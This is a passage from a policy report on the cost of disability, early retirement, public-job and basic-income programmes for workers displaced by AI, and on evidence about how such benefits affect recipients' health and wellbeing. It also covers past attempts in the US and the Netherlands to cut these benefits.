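Dynan and colleagues reach a similar number in their most severe scenario, in which AI gradually removes 6 percent of workers over thirty years, or about 10 million people in a labour force of about 170 million. That figure may be too low for the changes they describe, which are a 4-point fall in the participation rate and a 2-point rise in unemployment. The participation rate is a share of all adults, of whom there are about 270 million, so its fall alone would be about 11 million people. Adding the rise in unemployment brings the total to about 14 million.

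The next table uses 10 million and shows the yearly cost of each programme if it took in 10, 30 or 50 percent of them. It is a rough calculation in today's money and assumes that:

- disability insurance costs $34,300 per person, including Medicare
- early retirement costs $24,000, the lower end of what Norway's early pension paid, without health cover
- a public job costs $40,000, made up of full-time pay at $15 an hour and an allowance for benefits, supervision and materials
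- everyone would otherwise draw $6,000 in other benefits
- nobody would otherwise have found work, so there is no lost tax to count

| Share who enter | People | Disability insurance | Early retirement | Public jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million | $28 billion | $18 billion | $34 billion |
| 30% | 3 million | $85 billion | $54 billion | $102 billion |
| 50% | 5 million | $142 billion | $90 billion | $170 billion |

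If AI displaced 14 million people, each figure would be 40 percent higher.

Early retirement is cheapest only because it doesn't include health cover. If early retirees also got Medicare, at the same cost per person as disability recipients, early retirement would cost more per person than disability insurance. The net cost of public jobs would be lower than the table shows because workers would pay some of their wages back in tax, and lower still if the work were useful.

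Even the largest figure in the table is about 0.6 percent of current US GDP, and it is unlikely that half of the displaced would get disability benefits under today's rules. The two programmes would cost about $100 billion a year if people displaced by AI went onto disability benefits and into early retirement at the rates Lerch found for workers displaced by robots (about 10 and 39 percent), and if all the early retirees drew a public pension.

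The worst case would cost much more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave an 80 percent chance that labour force participation in 2050 would be between 45.5 and 61 percent if AI progresses rapidly. At 45.5 percent, about 37 million fewer people would be in the labour force than with slow progress. Putting half of them on disability insurance would cost about $520 billion a year, or 1.7 percent of current GDP. That is a smaller share than the Netherlands spent in 1990, but no American government has run a disability programme anywhere near that large.

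### Longer unemployment benefit

American unemployment insurance typically pays half of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks, up to a cap. Someone who earned $50,000 a year would get at most $12,500. The survey included a more generous version for people displaced by automation, which would pay 75 percent of the former wage for up to 18 months. The same worker could get up to $56,250, far less than the $233,500 or more that a disability award costs.

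If AI displaced 10 million people evenly over thirty years, about 333,000 would start claiming each year. If each claimed for 18 months, half a million people would be on the benefit at any time, and it would cost about $19 billion a year. If all 10 million lost their jobs at once, the benefit would cost $375 billion in the first year.

The first of these figures is too low, because many people who later found new jobs would claim as well. A longer benefit would also lead some of them to put off looking for work. The biggest problem is that people who still had no job after 18 months might move to disability insurance or early retirement, as many older Austrians did when their extended unemployment benefit ran out, and the government would then pay for those programmes as well as the longer benefit.

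Wage insurance would be cheaper where jobs exist. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that the wage top-ups in Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for themselves, because people went back to work sooner and earned more. Such top-ups would not help someone who could not find a job.

### A flat payment to every adult

The survey also asked about paying every adult $1,000 a month, which would cost $3.2 trillion a year for about 270 million people. Dynan and colleagues consider paying each person $15,000 a year. This would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

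Only about $120 billion of the $3.2 trillion would go to the 10 million displaced workers. The burden on everyone else would be smaller than the total, however, because most people would get back much of their extra tax. The flat payment would also reach people whom the other programmes miss, such as the 45-year-old accountant and the graduate who has never had a job.

In the survey's proposal, a value added tax (VAT) of 15 percent would fund the payment. The survey also paired a research programme costing about $120 billion a year with a VAT of 0.7 percent, which implies that each percentage point raises about $170 billion. At that rate, a 15 percent VAT would raise about $2.6 trillion, which is more than $600 billion short of the payment's cost. The survey's job guarantee came with a VAT of 0.5 percent, which would pay for about two million jobs at $40,000 each.

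The economists expected the flat payment to reduce labour force participation by 2 percentage points, or more than 5 million people. The cost of the payment therefore includes some of the tax these people would have paid. But if there were too few jobs for everyone who wanted one, others might take the jobs they left.

### When fewer people pay payroll tax

Disability insurance and public pensions depend heavily on taxes on wages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026), 91.3 percent of Social Security's revenue in 2025 came mainly from the payroll tax. When a worker loses a job and claims a benefit, the fund loses a contributor and gains a recipient. The Trustees' report gives the relationship as

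cost rate = (recipients × average benefit) ÷ (workers × average taxable pay)

In 2026 the disability fund's income is 1.81 percent of taxable pay and its cost is 1.53 percent, which leaves a surplus of roughly $30 billion. That surplus would cover cash benefits for about 1.5 million more people. Their Medicare coverage would be funded separately.

Now suppose that 3 million displaced workers joined the 7.1 million already on SSDI, and that the number of people in work fell by 6 percent:

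1.53 × (10.1 ÷ 7.1) ÷ 0.94 = 2.3 percent of taxable pay

The surplus would become a deficit of 0.5 percent of taxable pay. Most of the change would come from the new claims, and the smaller workforce would add about 0.14 percentage points.

The smaller workforce would hurt the pension fund more than the disability fund. If the 10 million displaced workers had each earned $50,000, Social Security would lose $62 billion a year in payroll tax, with $53 billion of the loss falling on the pension fund and $9 billion on the disability fund. The Social Security Trustees already expect the pension fund to run out of reserves in 2032, after which it could pay only 78 percent of promised benefits. They expect the disability fund to last through at least 2100, although in their most pessimistic projection it runs out in 2049. Moving displaced workers into public early pensions would therefore put more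 pressure on the pension fund, the weaker of the two, at least until the permanent reduction in benefits for claiming early had recovered much of the cost.

Specialists disagree about whether AI will weaken Social Security's finances. O'Brien's *How AI Could Cause Social Security to Run Out of Money Sooner* quotes Jen Burdick, a lawyer who helps people claim disability benefits, warning that workers replaced by machines "aren't paying into the trust fund". Biggs, who used to work at the Social Security Administration, expects AI to make people more productive, which could raise the wages that the payroll tax depends on.

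The survey's forecasts give some support to Biggs. With rapid progress, the median economist expected workers to receive 45 percent of national income in 2050, down from about 55 percent in 2025. The main forecast, which allows for any rate of progress, was 50 percent. But economists also expected rapid progress to produce a larger economy, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion in the main forecast. Workers would then receive about $24.6 trillion, compared with $21.9 trillion, so total pay could be higher even though fewer people had jobs.

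This calculation combines answers to separate questions, so it is only a rough guide. The extra pay might also go mostly to high earners, and in 2026 the payroll tax does not apply to earnings above $184,500. In Dynan and colleagues' most severe scenario, AI does not raise wages at all, and owners of capital receive the whole gain.

### Faster growth and taxes on capital

The government would still have more money in that scenario than it would without AI. After thirty years, the economy would be 35 percent larger. Federal debt would rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to about 126 percent, instead of 175 percent without AI.

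Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect only 15 percent of the new income, because taxes on capital are lower and easier to avoid than taxes on wages. If it collected 25.9 percent, the average federal tax rate for the richest fifth of households, debt would fall by 94 percent of GDP instead of 49 percent. A higher tax on capital could therefore raise a lot of money, though it would discourage investment and lead some owners to move their capital abroad.

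Even at 15 percent, a tax on the new income would raise about 5 percent of what GDP would have been without AI. Giving all 10 million displaced workers public jobs would cost a net $340 billion or so a year, about 1.1 percent of current GDP. On these assumptions, the country could afford any of the three programmes. But the disability and pension funds depend on the payroll tax, so Congress would have to transfer the new revenue to them.

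Governments would also have less spare money than the debt figures suggest. In a milder scenario with the same type of budget projection, three quarters of the improvement comes from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions, for example, would fall behind average incomes, and so would spending on education and transport. If voters demanded that spending keep pace, much of the improvement would disappear. The estimates also leave out the extra benefits that displaced workers would claim.

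Countries that import AI would have more trouble taxing the gains. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares a country that owns its AI, such as the United States, with one that pays foreign companies to use it, such as Britain. In the simulation, much of the profit leaves the second country as licence fees, which taxes on company profits, robots and computing power largely miss. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country, or on the fees as they go abroad, captures this money. When the simulated government promises everyone an income without raising enough tax, its debt grows out of control.

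The simulation depends heavily on its assumptions and is not a forecast. But the problem it describes could affect European countries with generous disability and early retirement benefits. If firms there replaced workers with American AI, governments would lose payroll tax revenue and face more benefit claims, while much of the profit would go to US companies.

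## What the programmes do to health and wellbeing

People who lose a job lose their wages, their daily routine and often some respect. Disability and early retirement benefits replace part of the wages. They usually keep recipients out of work, which spares them a hard job but leaves them without a daily routine. The benefits also affect recipients' social standing, because people respect pensioners more than they respect the unemployed. Applicants for disability benefits must first convince officials that they are unfit for work, which can take months or years.

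These effects can work against each other, so whether a benefit helps people depends on what they would have had instead. If a 57-year-old machinist stops work and starts to draw a benefit, researchers could compare him with several different people.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| A similar man on a smaller benefit | Income |
| A similar man whose claim officials refused | Income, health insurance and work |
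| A similar man who still has his job | Work, standing and some income |
| A similar man whose job pays the same as the benefit | Work and standing |
| Himself a year earlier, when he was already unemployed | Mainly standing |

### Early retirement and death in Austria

Sick people retire sooner, so the fact that early retirees die younger than people who keep working is weak evidence that early retirement harms health. Kuhn and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the Austrian programme that extended older workers' unemployment benefits in some districts but not in others. They compared people who were eligible for the programme with people who were not, whether or not they retired early. Eligibility depended on where people worked and when they were born, which should have had little to do with their health.

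The records cover 358,694 men and 162,979 women with long careers outside the steel industry, and run to 2017. Eligible men stopped work 0.458 years earlier, or about five and a half months, and 0.67 percentage points more of them died before they turned 73. If the programme affected deaths only by making men retire earlier, then

effect of retiring one year earlier = 0.67 ÷ 0.458 = about 1.5 percentage points

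A year of early retirement raised men's risk of dying before 73 by 5.5 percent, from a baseline of about 27 percent. NBER's *Early Retirement and Mortality Rates of Blue-Collar Men* (2018) reports an increase of 6.8 percent, which comes from an earlier version of the study. A year of early retirement also shortened men's lives by an average of 2.2 months, not counting any effect after age 73. Eligible women stopped work eight and a half months earlier, but their death rates did not clearly change.

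A simple comparison of men who retired at different ages would have suggested an increase of 2.43 points per year. Poor health before retirement probably explains much of the gap between 2.43 and 1.5.

The harm was clearest among manual workers, men with a history of sick leave and men with shorter careers. Kuhn and colleagues found no significant effect among white-collar men. However, these groups are small, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance. Only the difference between men with and without past sick leave was statistically significant.

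#### Why the men died sooner

Lost income over a lifetime does not convincingly explain the extra deaths. Eligible men earned about €12,000 less between the ages of 50 and 73, but benefits made up most of the loss, and their total income fell by only about 1 percent. However, their income was lower mainly between 53 and 58, and extra deaths rose fastest between 55 and 58. A man with no savings could have gone without things he needed in those years, even if his pension later made up the difference.

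Changes in daily life are the other main possible explanation. Kuhn and colleagues cite research that links retirement to less physical and mental activity and to unhealthier habits. In a 2010 version of the study, they also found that cardiovascular disorders were a more common cause of death among eligible workers, which fits this explanation. But social security records don't cover smoking, drinking or exercise, so the link remains a conjecture.

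The shock of being laid off does not seem to be the cause, because each year of early retirement had a similar effect on men whose firm had closed and on men whose firm had not. The type of benefit did not clearly matter either. The estimated effect was 1.65 points for men young enough to retire through disability insurance and 1.02 points for men who could go straight to an old-age pension, a difference that could easily be chance. If having to prove they were unfit for work did men serious extra harm, the gap would probably be clearer.

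The difference between men and women is also uncertain, since it was only weakly significant for deaths before 73 and not significant for age at death. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that women may cope better with big changes, adopt fewer bad habits in retirement or suffer less from a loss of status.

### Where early retirement did no harm

Most of the other studies that Kuhn and colleagues review found no increase in deaths, and two found a benefit.

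| Who retired earlier or later | Effect of earlier retirement on deaths |
|---|---|
| Norwegians with access to an early pension | None before 77 |
| Swedish local government workers whose pension age rose by two years | None |
| Dutch civil servants offered early retirement | Fewer deaths within five years |
| Swedish army officers offered early retirement | Better health |
| American men reaching 62, when they can first claim Social Security | 2 percent more deaths in that month |

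The Dutch civil servants and Swedish officers had more education and higher pay than average, while the Austrians who responded to the programme tended to be manual workers in poor health. A former officer may have found it easier to fill his time, and his pension was probably larger. The American men were more like the Austrians. About 31 percent of them claimed their pension in the first month they could.

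The Norwegian result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The reform changed the retirement age by only two to three and a half months, so a modest effect on deaths would have been hard to detect. The estimates for men all suggested harm, but were too imprecise to establish it.

All of these studies measure the effects of retiring earlier instead of working longer, but many displaced workers do not have that choice. If nobody would hire the machinist after his factory closed, an early pension could not harm him by taking him out of work. The Austrian estimate is a reason for caution about schemes that draw in people who could still have found a job, but it is a poor guide to the effect on people who could not.

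### Disability benefits and the value of money

Disability recipients are much sicker than most early retirees. About 14 percent of Americans who joined SSDI between 2006 and 2010 died within four years, or roughly 35 in every 1,000 each year.

In *Disability Insurance Income Saves Lives*, Gelber, Moore and colleagues (2022) studied whether larger payments would have prevented some deaths among disability insurance recipients. They compared 3.6 million people who had all passed the same screening and faced the same rules about work, but received different amounts.

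The benefit formula becomes less generous above a threshold of past earnings, which was $960 a month in 2020. An extra $100 a month in past earnings raises the benefit by $90 below the threshold, but by only $32 above it. Better-paid people tend to be healthier, but that pattern should not change abruptly at $960. If death rates fall quickly with past earnings below the threshold and more slowly above it, the likely reason is that the benefit also rises more slowly there.

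Gelber and colleagues found such a bend at this boundary and at another that limits family benefits. They estimate that an extra $1,000 a year lowered the annual death rate by 0.18 to 0.35 percentage points, or about two to four deaths per 1,000 recipients. They found no effect at a third boundary, where benefits averaged $28,896, so extra money seems to protect poorer recipients.

At the two lower boundaries, saving a year of life cost between $36,000 and $65,000. American researchers usually value a year of life at $50,000 to $150,000, so higher benefits for poor recipients may be worth paying for the years of life saved alone.

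People displaced from work might gain less than these figures imply, because the effect was smaller for people with back problems or mental disorders, whose claims are more likely to depend on their job prospects. It was largest for recipients with illnesses such as cancer and heart disease, and for those approved without an appeal. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Gelber and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which disability income affected men's and women's death rates in opposite directions.

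### Fewer bankruptcies and lost homes

Disability benefits can greatly improve people's lives without lengthening them. In *Disability and Distress*, Deshpande, Gross and Su (2021) linked American disability records to court and property records. Because the rules make it easier to qualify at 50 and 55, they compared applicants just past one of these birthdays with slightly younger applicants who had similar problems but were less likely to receive benefits. Receiving benefits reduced the risk of bankruptcy by 20 percent, foreclosure by 33 percent and having to sell a home by 15 percent.

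The comparison group was applicants whom officials had refused at the first stage. Some of them later won on appeal, so part of the improvement comes from getting the money sooner. Recipients also eventually get health insurance, and the method cannot separate its effect from that of the cash.

The other changes suggest that these home sales were often a sign of trouble. In a draft of the study, Deshpande, Gross and Su (2019) found that recipients also bought more homes, and that most of the change in housing figures came from people buying their first home or keeping the one they had. They also estimated that households cut their spending by about $6,300 a year around a foreclosure.

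Bankruptcies, foreclosures and evictions all peaked around the time people applied for disability benefits, then fell, even among those who were refused. Many applicants had therefore run out of other options before they applied. American rules can prolong the trouble by limiting what applicants can earn while they wait for a decision. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that shorter waits would be valuable, although quicker decisions might cost more to administer and would attract more applicants.

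### When an award does harm

*The effect of disability insurance receipt on mortality* (Black, French and colleagues, 2024) compares people who won their benefit on appeal with people who lost. The Social Security Administration assigns appeals to judges at random, and some judges are more lenient than others, so the choice of judge can decide a borderline case. If borderline applicants who get lenient judges die at a different rate from those who get strict ones, the benefit is probably responsible.

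For these borderline applicants, an award raised the chance of dying within ten years by 2.8 percentage points. Sicker applicants, whom most judges would have approved, were less likely to die if they got the benefit. The benefit also appeared to lower the death rate among people with expensive illnesses such as cancer.

An award gives people cash and health insurance, which should help them survive, but it also discourages work. In an earlier draft, Black, French and colleagues (2017) explain that these effects can offset each other. A woman with advanced cancer loses little by not working and gains a lot from the money and treatment. A man with moderate back pain might have gone back to work if the judge had refused him, and losing that work may harm him more than the money helps.

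Some of the apparent harm could come from gaps in the death records. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the Social Security Administration has more reason to record the deaths of people it pays than of people it refused. Missing deaths among those refused would make the benefit look more dangerous than it is. Black and his co-authors argue that this problem is small.

#### Why the American studies disagree

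Gelber and colleagues found that disability income lowers the risk of death, while Black and colleagues found that being awarded disability benefits can raise it. Both can be right because they measured different effects. Gelber and colleagues compared larger and smaller payments among people already on the benefit, which isolates the effect of money. Black and colleagues compared having the benefit with not having it, and having it also affects whether people work.

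The studies also covered different people. Gelber and colleagues found the largest gains among applicants who were approved at the first attempt, and a study of appeals leaves those people out because they had no need to appeal. Borderline applicants often have back problems or mental disorders, and extra money did less to reduce deaths in those groups. For them, even a modest harm from leaving work could outweigh the gain from the cash.

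If this explanation is right, the requirement to stay out of work causes the harm, not the payment. Letting borderline recipients keep more of the benefit when they take a job could preserve most of their financial security with less damage to their health. But it would cost more if many people who now work applied.

None of these comparisons isolates the strain of proving oneself unfit for work. Everyone in the study of judges had gone through an appeal, and everyone in the study of payment levels had won benefits. An applicant may spend two years collecting evidence of what he cannot do, which probably affects how some applicants see themselves. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare people who got the same money with and without having to prove they were unfit.

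### Work compared with the same money

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a job is good for people only because it pays. The study involved 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh, where they were not allowed to hold formal jobs. Only 11 percent had worked in the previous month, and 78 percent showed signs of depression.

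The researchers randomly divided the refugees into three groups. The first group got a job walking through their part of the camp four times a day and noting what their neighbours were doing. The work took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, for eight weeks. The second group received the same money for answering a weekly survey. The third answered the survey for a small fee.

Hussam and colleagues combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, control over one's life and stability into one index. The job raised the index by 0.21 units compared with the small fee. Cash alone raised it by 0.06 units, which could have been chance. Workers were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than people who got the small fee. The average improvement in depression was almost as large as the pre-experiment difference between refugees who had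 lost a loved one in the violence and those who had not.

Workers also felt physically ill less often and did better in memory and arithmetic tests. They may have given cheerful answers to please their employers, but that would not explain their better test scores.

After eight weeks, 69 percent of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. Most of these would have chosen the unpaid work over an easier activity that paid about $2.50, which was as much as the average participant had in savings. Some may have hoped that the work would lead to a paid job, although a certificate meant to improve their prospects made no difference to their wellbeing.

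The clearest explanation for the gains is standing within the family, as people with the job felt more valuable to their relatives. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that company, usefulness to the community or changes to the rest of the day explained the gains, but could not rule these out because they did not vary these features of the job separately.

The job was short, part-time and fairly pleasant, and the refugees had almost nothing else to do, so the results might not apply to a bored clerk in a full-time public job or a displaced accountant with savings and hobbies. In a 2021 draft, Hussam and colleagues reported that the gains were concentrated among men, so the work may also have mattered more to people who felt they should provide for a family. Still, the experiment shows that cash does not always fully replace work, even among very poor people. The gain in recognition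 at Marienthal supports this, though participants there also had more money.

### From unemployed to retired

A change of status can make people happier even if they still have no job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, followed Germans aged 50 and over in a national survey that asked them each year to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They compared the last rating before retirement with the first one after it.

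| Situation before retirement | People | Satisfaction before | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2,115 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Long-term unemployed | 696 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

The unemployed had no job before or after retiring, and their income rose by only about 6 percent. Hetschko and colleagues think they felt better because, once retired, they no longer fell short of society's expectation that people of working age have a job.

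Researchers found that retirement raised satisfaction by 0.41 points more for long-term unemployed men than for employed men, after adjusting for health, income and other differences. Women who had been unemployed only once, just before they retired, gained almost nothing, but women with earlier spells of unemployment did gain.

Retirement also spares people the strain of looking for work. According to VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, a summary by the same researchers, life satisfaction rose by about 0.3 points for a typical long-term unemployed man who retired, and by nearly 0.7 for one who had been looking for a job. Marriage, by comparison, raises it by about 0.2 points. Some of the jobseekers' gain probably came from no longer having to send applications and read rejections, but men who were not looking gained too.

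People who felt better might have chosen to retire, which would reverse cause and effect. German rules made this less likely by requiring many unemployed people on means-tested benefits to claim a pension as soon as they were eligible. In a later presentation, Hetschko and colleagues reported a larger gain among people whose retirement was not their own choice.

However, the researchers studied only people who did not intend to work again. Someone who still wants a job may not feel retired even if a benefit office classifies them as a pensioner. VoxEU warns against treating the results as a case for compulsory retirement.

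#### What relabelling is worth

These findings help to explain why people might prefer indirect support to an equal payment that openly labels them unemployed. A pension can restore some of their social standing, which benefits them even if the pension also lowers the official unemployment rate. Theories that treat indirect support purely as a way to hide unemployment from voters omit this benefit.

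Disability insurance may offer something similar, since sick people are not expected to work either. In the Netherlands, it was more respectable than unemployment insurance. But the German study did not cover people who moved onto disability benefits. Claimants have to be declared officially unfit for work, and they may find that label harder to accept than "retired".

The German results do not contradict the Austrian ones. Most of the harm in Austria probably came from leaving work, whereas the Germans who became happier when they retired had stopped working years earlier. The happiness of employed Germans did not change on average when they retired. Life satisfaction is also different from health, so a man might be content with a retirement in which he moves less and drinks more.

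### Good days and good lives

A 2010 study cited by Hetschko and colleagues found that the long-term unemployed felt about as good over the whole day as employed people, but were much less satisfied with their lives. Although they felt sadder during comparable activities, they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. A summary published by SPSP, a society of psychologists, describes most unemployed people as able to enjoy their days, but unhappy when they reflect on their lives.

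This suggests that the unemployed are unhappy more because they have lost standing than because their days are empty. It is also a reason to be careful with surveys, because a programme could improve people's days without improving their opinion of their lives, or the reverse.

Germany's workfare schemes, which give benefit recipients low-paid public work, appear to improve participants' day-to-day wellbeing. In *The subjective well-being of workfare participants*, Knabe, Schöb and Weimann (2017) compared participants with unemployed people and people in ordinary jobs. Participants were more satisfied with their lives than the unemployed but less so than the employed. Their emotional wellbeing during the day was the highest of the three groups.

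The schemes may have given people something to do and some company, but only part of the respect that goes with a regular job. The comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment, because labour offices may have picked people who were already more cheerful or more active. The blog post *Knabe, Schöb, and Weimann (2017) on the Well-Being of Workfare Participants* (2018) adds that the interviews took place in 2008 and covered 1,055 people, 341 of them in workfare. The interviews show how participants felt at the time, but not whether the schemes caused those feelings.

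### If joblessness becomes common

If AI put a large share of people out of work, being unemployed might carry less shame. Hetschko and colleagues cite studies from Britain, Australia, South Africa and Germany in which the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people was smaller where unemployment was higher. Stutzer and Lalive used a more direct measure of the social expectation to work, which was each region's support for cutting unemployment benefits in a referendum. The gap was also smaller where support for the cuts was weaker.

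Where many people are losing their jobs, the gap may shrink because those who still have one worry more and become less happy, not because the unemployed feel better. Regional differences in unemployment are also small compared with what mass displacement would bring, and a whole country's expectations might change more slowly than one town's.

The refugee camps are a closer example of a place where hardly anyone has a job, and working there improved wellbeing far more than cash did. A job should have made little difference if shame depended only on being out of work when others were not. Work still mattered to the refugees despite widespread joblessness, perhaps because they kept the expectations they grew up with in Myanmar, or because a job brought special prestige when so few people had one.

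People whose identity depends heavily on their careers might find the change hardest. *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early* (Hills, 2026), a commentary by a former president of *The Washington Post*, compares displacement by AI with retirement. It cites a Swedish study in which retirees whose self-esteem had depended on success at work were more prone to depressive symptoms. In a Chinese study, former leaders of state work units were more depressed than other retirees, though those who stayed socially active were partly protected.

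Hills assumes that losing a role has the same psychological effect however it ends, but this may be wrong. A retired manager can look back on a finished career, while a displaced one may feel that a machine has made his or her career worthless. But when many colleagues lose their jobs at once, it is harder for them to see the loss as a personal failure. The Austrian figures are also a reason for doubt, because early retirement clearly raised deaths among manual workers but not among white-collar men.

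Money would probably matter as much as before, since a payment that prevents a foreclosure does so whether or not the neighbours have jobs. Relabelling unemployed people as pensioners is less likely to help as much as before. A pension improves an unemployed man's standing because people think worse of the unemployed than of pensioners, and the improvement would shrink if they stopped thinking that way.

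Relabelling may also work only for people near the usual retirement age. Everyone in the German study was at least 50, and more than half of the long-term unemployed first called themselves retired at 61 or 62. A displaced accountant of 45 would find it harder to think of himself as a pensioner, and his friends might not see him as one. He might qualify for a disability benefit, but the American evidence suggests that borderline recipients may be worse off for staying out of work. A public job would suit him better if it were useful enough for other people to respect.

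## How governments tried to close these programmes, and which closures lasted

A government that cuts a disability benefit or an early pension takes income, and sometimes social standing, from people who have usually stopped looking for work. Political scientists use the term "retrenchment" for attempts to cut or close a benefit. Some attempts collapsed within three or four years, while others still hold after decades. In the Netherlands, reforms narrowed one scheme, but it later widened again because the country had too few doctors.

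### The American reviews of 1981–84

In 1980 Congress ordered the Social Security Administration to check every three years whether people on SSDI were still disabled, unless their condition was permanent. The programme had grown quickly in the early 1970s, and officials were reviewing only about 150,000 cases a year. The agency began the new reviews in March 1981, nine months early. Collins and Erfle, in *Social Security Disability Benefits Reform Act of 1984*, attribute the early start largely to a draft report by congressional auditors. The auditors thought that up to one in five disabled workers on the programme might be ineligible, at a cost of $2 billion a year.

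Officials used factors such as age and time on benefits to pick for review the people who seemed least likely to be disabled. They could stop a person's benefits, even after ten years, without showing that the person's health had improved. According to the Social Security Administration's *A History of the Social Security Disability Programs* (1986), critics complained that reviewers treated these cases like new claims and gave no weight to the earlier award.

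By the end of May 1982, state agencies had decided about 240,000 cases and stopped benefits in 44 percent of them, according to federal auditors at GAO. Of the people who appealed to a judge, 61 to 67 percent won their benefits back. Counts for the whole period differ. Congressional researchers, cited in NOSSCR's *Cutting Social Security Disability Benefits Can Backfire Horribly*, counted 1.2 million reviews, 490,000 termination notices and 200,000 successful appeals between 1982 and 1984. The Los Angeles Times' *Social Security Plans New Tests of Disability Pay* reports more than 1.4 million reviews, with about 40 percent of recipients losing benefits and nearly half of those getting them back.

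Claimants filed about 62,000 disability cases in the federal courts between 1982 and 1984. Most appeals courts ruled that the agency had to find some medical improvement, or else presume that a recipient was still disabled. One federal judge concluded that officials had used the reviews to apply an illegal "covert policy" of cutting benefits for people with mental impairments.

States also resisted the reviews. Their agencies carried them out, and their governors had to deal with the people who lost benefits. By April 1984, only 26 of 53 state and territorial agencies were running the reviews as Washington required. Seven had stopped by their own decision or their governor's, and courts had stopped another seven. Most of the rest were following standards that courts had imposed.

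The Reagan administration backed down gradually. In June 1983 it exempted most people with mental illness from the reviews and began choosing cases more randomly. In January 1984 it still opposed new legislation, estimating that the House bill would cost $6 billion over five years, but in April it suspended all reviews. Congress unanimously passed the Disability Benefits Reform Act that September, and Reagan signed it in October.

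Under the 1984 law, officials can usually stop a benefit only if they have substantial evidence that the recipient's health has improved and that he can work. They can also stop it in some other cases, such as when the original award was a mistake or the recipient already has a substantial job. The standard has lasted, and according to *Social Security Updates Disability Review Policy on Medical Improvement* (2026), the agency revised its instructions for applying it in October 2026.

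The reviews saved much less than they would have if every termination notice had taken effect. Appeals restored many benefits, and from early 1983 recipients could keep their payments while they appealed to a judge. The attempt to shrink the programme also led to the 1984 law, which told officials to consider the combined effect of several minor impairments and to rewrite the test for mental illness. Autor and Duggan found that layoffs led to many more applications after 1984 than before, so the law probably helped the programme to grow.

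Less dramatic cuts from the same years lasted longer. Congress made the benefit formula less generous in 1977, and in 1980 it limited the total a disabled worker's family could receive. The Social Security Administration's *Trends in the Social Security and Supplemental Security Income Disability Programs* suggests that lower benefits probably contributed to a fall in new awards between 1977 and 1982. The family limit still exists, and is one of the boundaries that Gelber and colleagues used to study death rates. Reviews also continued, in a milder form. In 1996 the agency planned to double their number and expected to save about $3 for every $1 spent.

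### The American rule on age

In 2025, Social Security officials drafted a rule that would have made age almost irrelevant to disability claims. A 57-year-old machinist with a bad back would have had no better chance of qualifying than a 25-year-old man with the same back. The rule would also have replaced the government's outdated list of jobs with a modern one. Officials had come close to finishing a similar rule during Donald Trump's first term.

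Mark Warshawsky, who worked on that earlier version, argues that the present rules wrongly assume that middle-aged manual workers cannot adapt to desk jobs, even those needing little training. He points out that people now live longer and work later. Disability advocates replied that a former miner without a high school education would face age discrimination, would have to learn unfamiliar skills, and might live in a rural area with hardly any desk jobs.

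ProPublica reported that the rule could have led officials to refuse benefits to at least 830,000 people, mostly older manual workers. Jack Smalligan of the Urban Institute, a think tank, estimated that 500,000 people would lose access to SSDI over ten years if the rule reduced eligibility by 10 percent. He chose 10 percent as an illustration because nobody outside the government had seen the rule's text.

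On 13 November 2025, a small group of advocates met two senior White House officials, James Blair and Russell Vought. Two people who were there said Vought told the group the proposed rule "isn't going to be happening". The advocates had sent the White House an article showing that many of the people who would lose out were miners and factory workers in states such as West Virginia and Kentucky, where Trump has loyal supporters. A polling firm close to Trump had also found that his older voters would overwhelmingly oppose such a change, and Democrats had just done well in elections. More than 160 House Democrats had written to the agency to oppose the rule.

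The government never announced that it had dropped the rule. A White House official told Nextgov/FCW that the White House had not seen any such proposal (*SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands*). The rule is not among the fifteen entries on the agency's next list of planned rules, from July 2026 (Empire Justice Center, *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda*).

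Nobody lost a benefit and the government saved nothing. But some claimants would have gained from the new list of jobs, which the agency had been preparing since 2012. Smalligan, who had warned about the rule's effects, called dropping it a "lost opportunity" to use better data.

### The Dutch re-examinations of 1993

From 1993 the Dutch government also applied a stricter test for disability benefits, both to new applicants and to existing recipients aged 50 or under. *Social Support Substitution and the Earnings Rebound* (Borghans, Gielen and Luttmer, 2014) explains how the test worked.

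Before 1993, Dutch officials had to find at least five suitable occupations to work out what a claimant could still earn. If they could not, they classed the claimant as fully disabled. After 1993 they needed only three, and they could search a region about three times as large and include jobs far below the claimant's level of education.

Suppose a man earned €3,000 a month before he hurt his back, and officials find four occupations he could still do, paying €2,100, €2,000, €1,900 and €1,500. Under the old rules four was too few, so he counted as fully disabled and received 70 percent of his old wage, or €2,100. Under the new rules, officials averaged the three best-paid occupations:

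(€2,100 + €2,000 + €1,900) ÷ 3 = €2,000

His loss of earning capacity was now a third, so the scheme paid him 21 percent of his old wage, or €630. His back was no better, and nobody had offered him any of the jobs.

Officials re-examined the youngest recipients first, in 1994, and worked up through the age groups. In November 1996, before they reached people who had been 45 to 50 in 1993, parliament voted to judge that group by the old rules. Borghans and colleagues could therefore compare people who turned 45 just before the cut-off date, who were judged by the old rules, with people who turned 45 just after it, who were judged by the new ones.

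The stricter test reduced the average benefit by €1,076 a year, or about 10 percent. By 1999 it had moved about 4 percent of recipients off the scheme. The people affected had been on disability benefits for more than a decade on average, yet many found work or worked more. Their earnings rose by 62 cents for each euro of benefit they lost. Other benefits replaced 30 cents at first, but only 14 cents by 2005.

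Extra earnings and other benefits together replaced nearly all of the money these people had lost. Even among those officials had classed as fully disabled, earnings replaced about half. This is strong evidence that some people in the Dutch scheme could work, at least in the job market of the late 1990s. Individual results may have varied widely, with some people earning much more than they lost and others finding no work.

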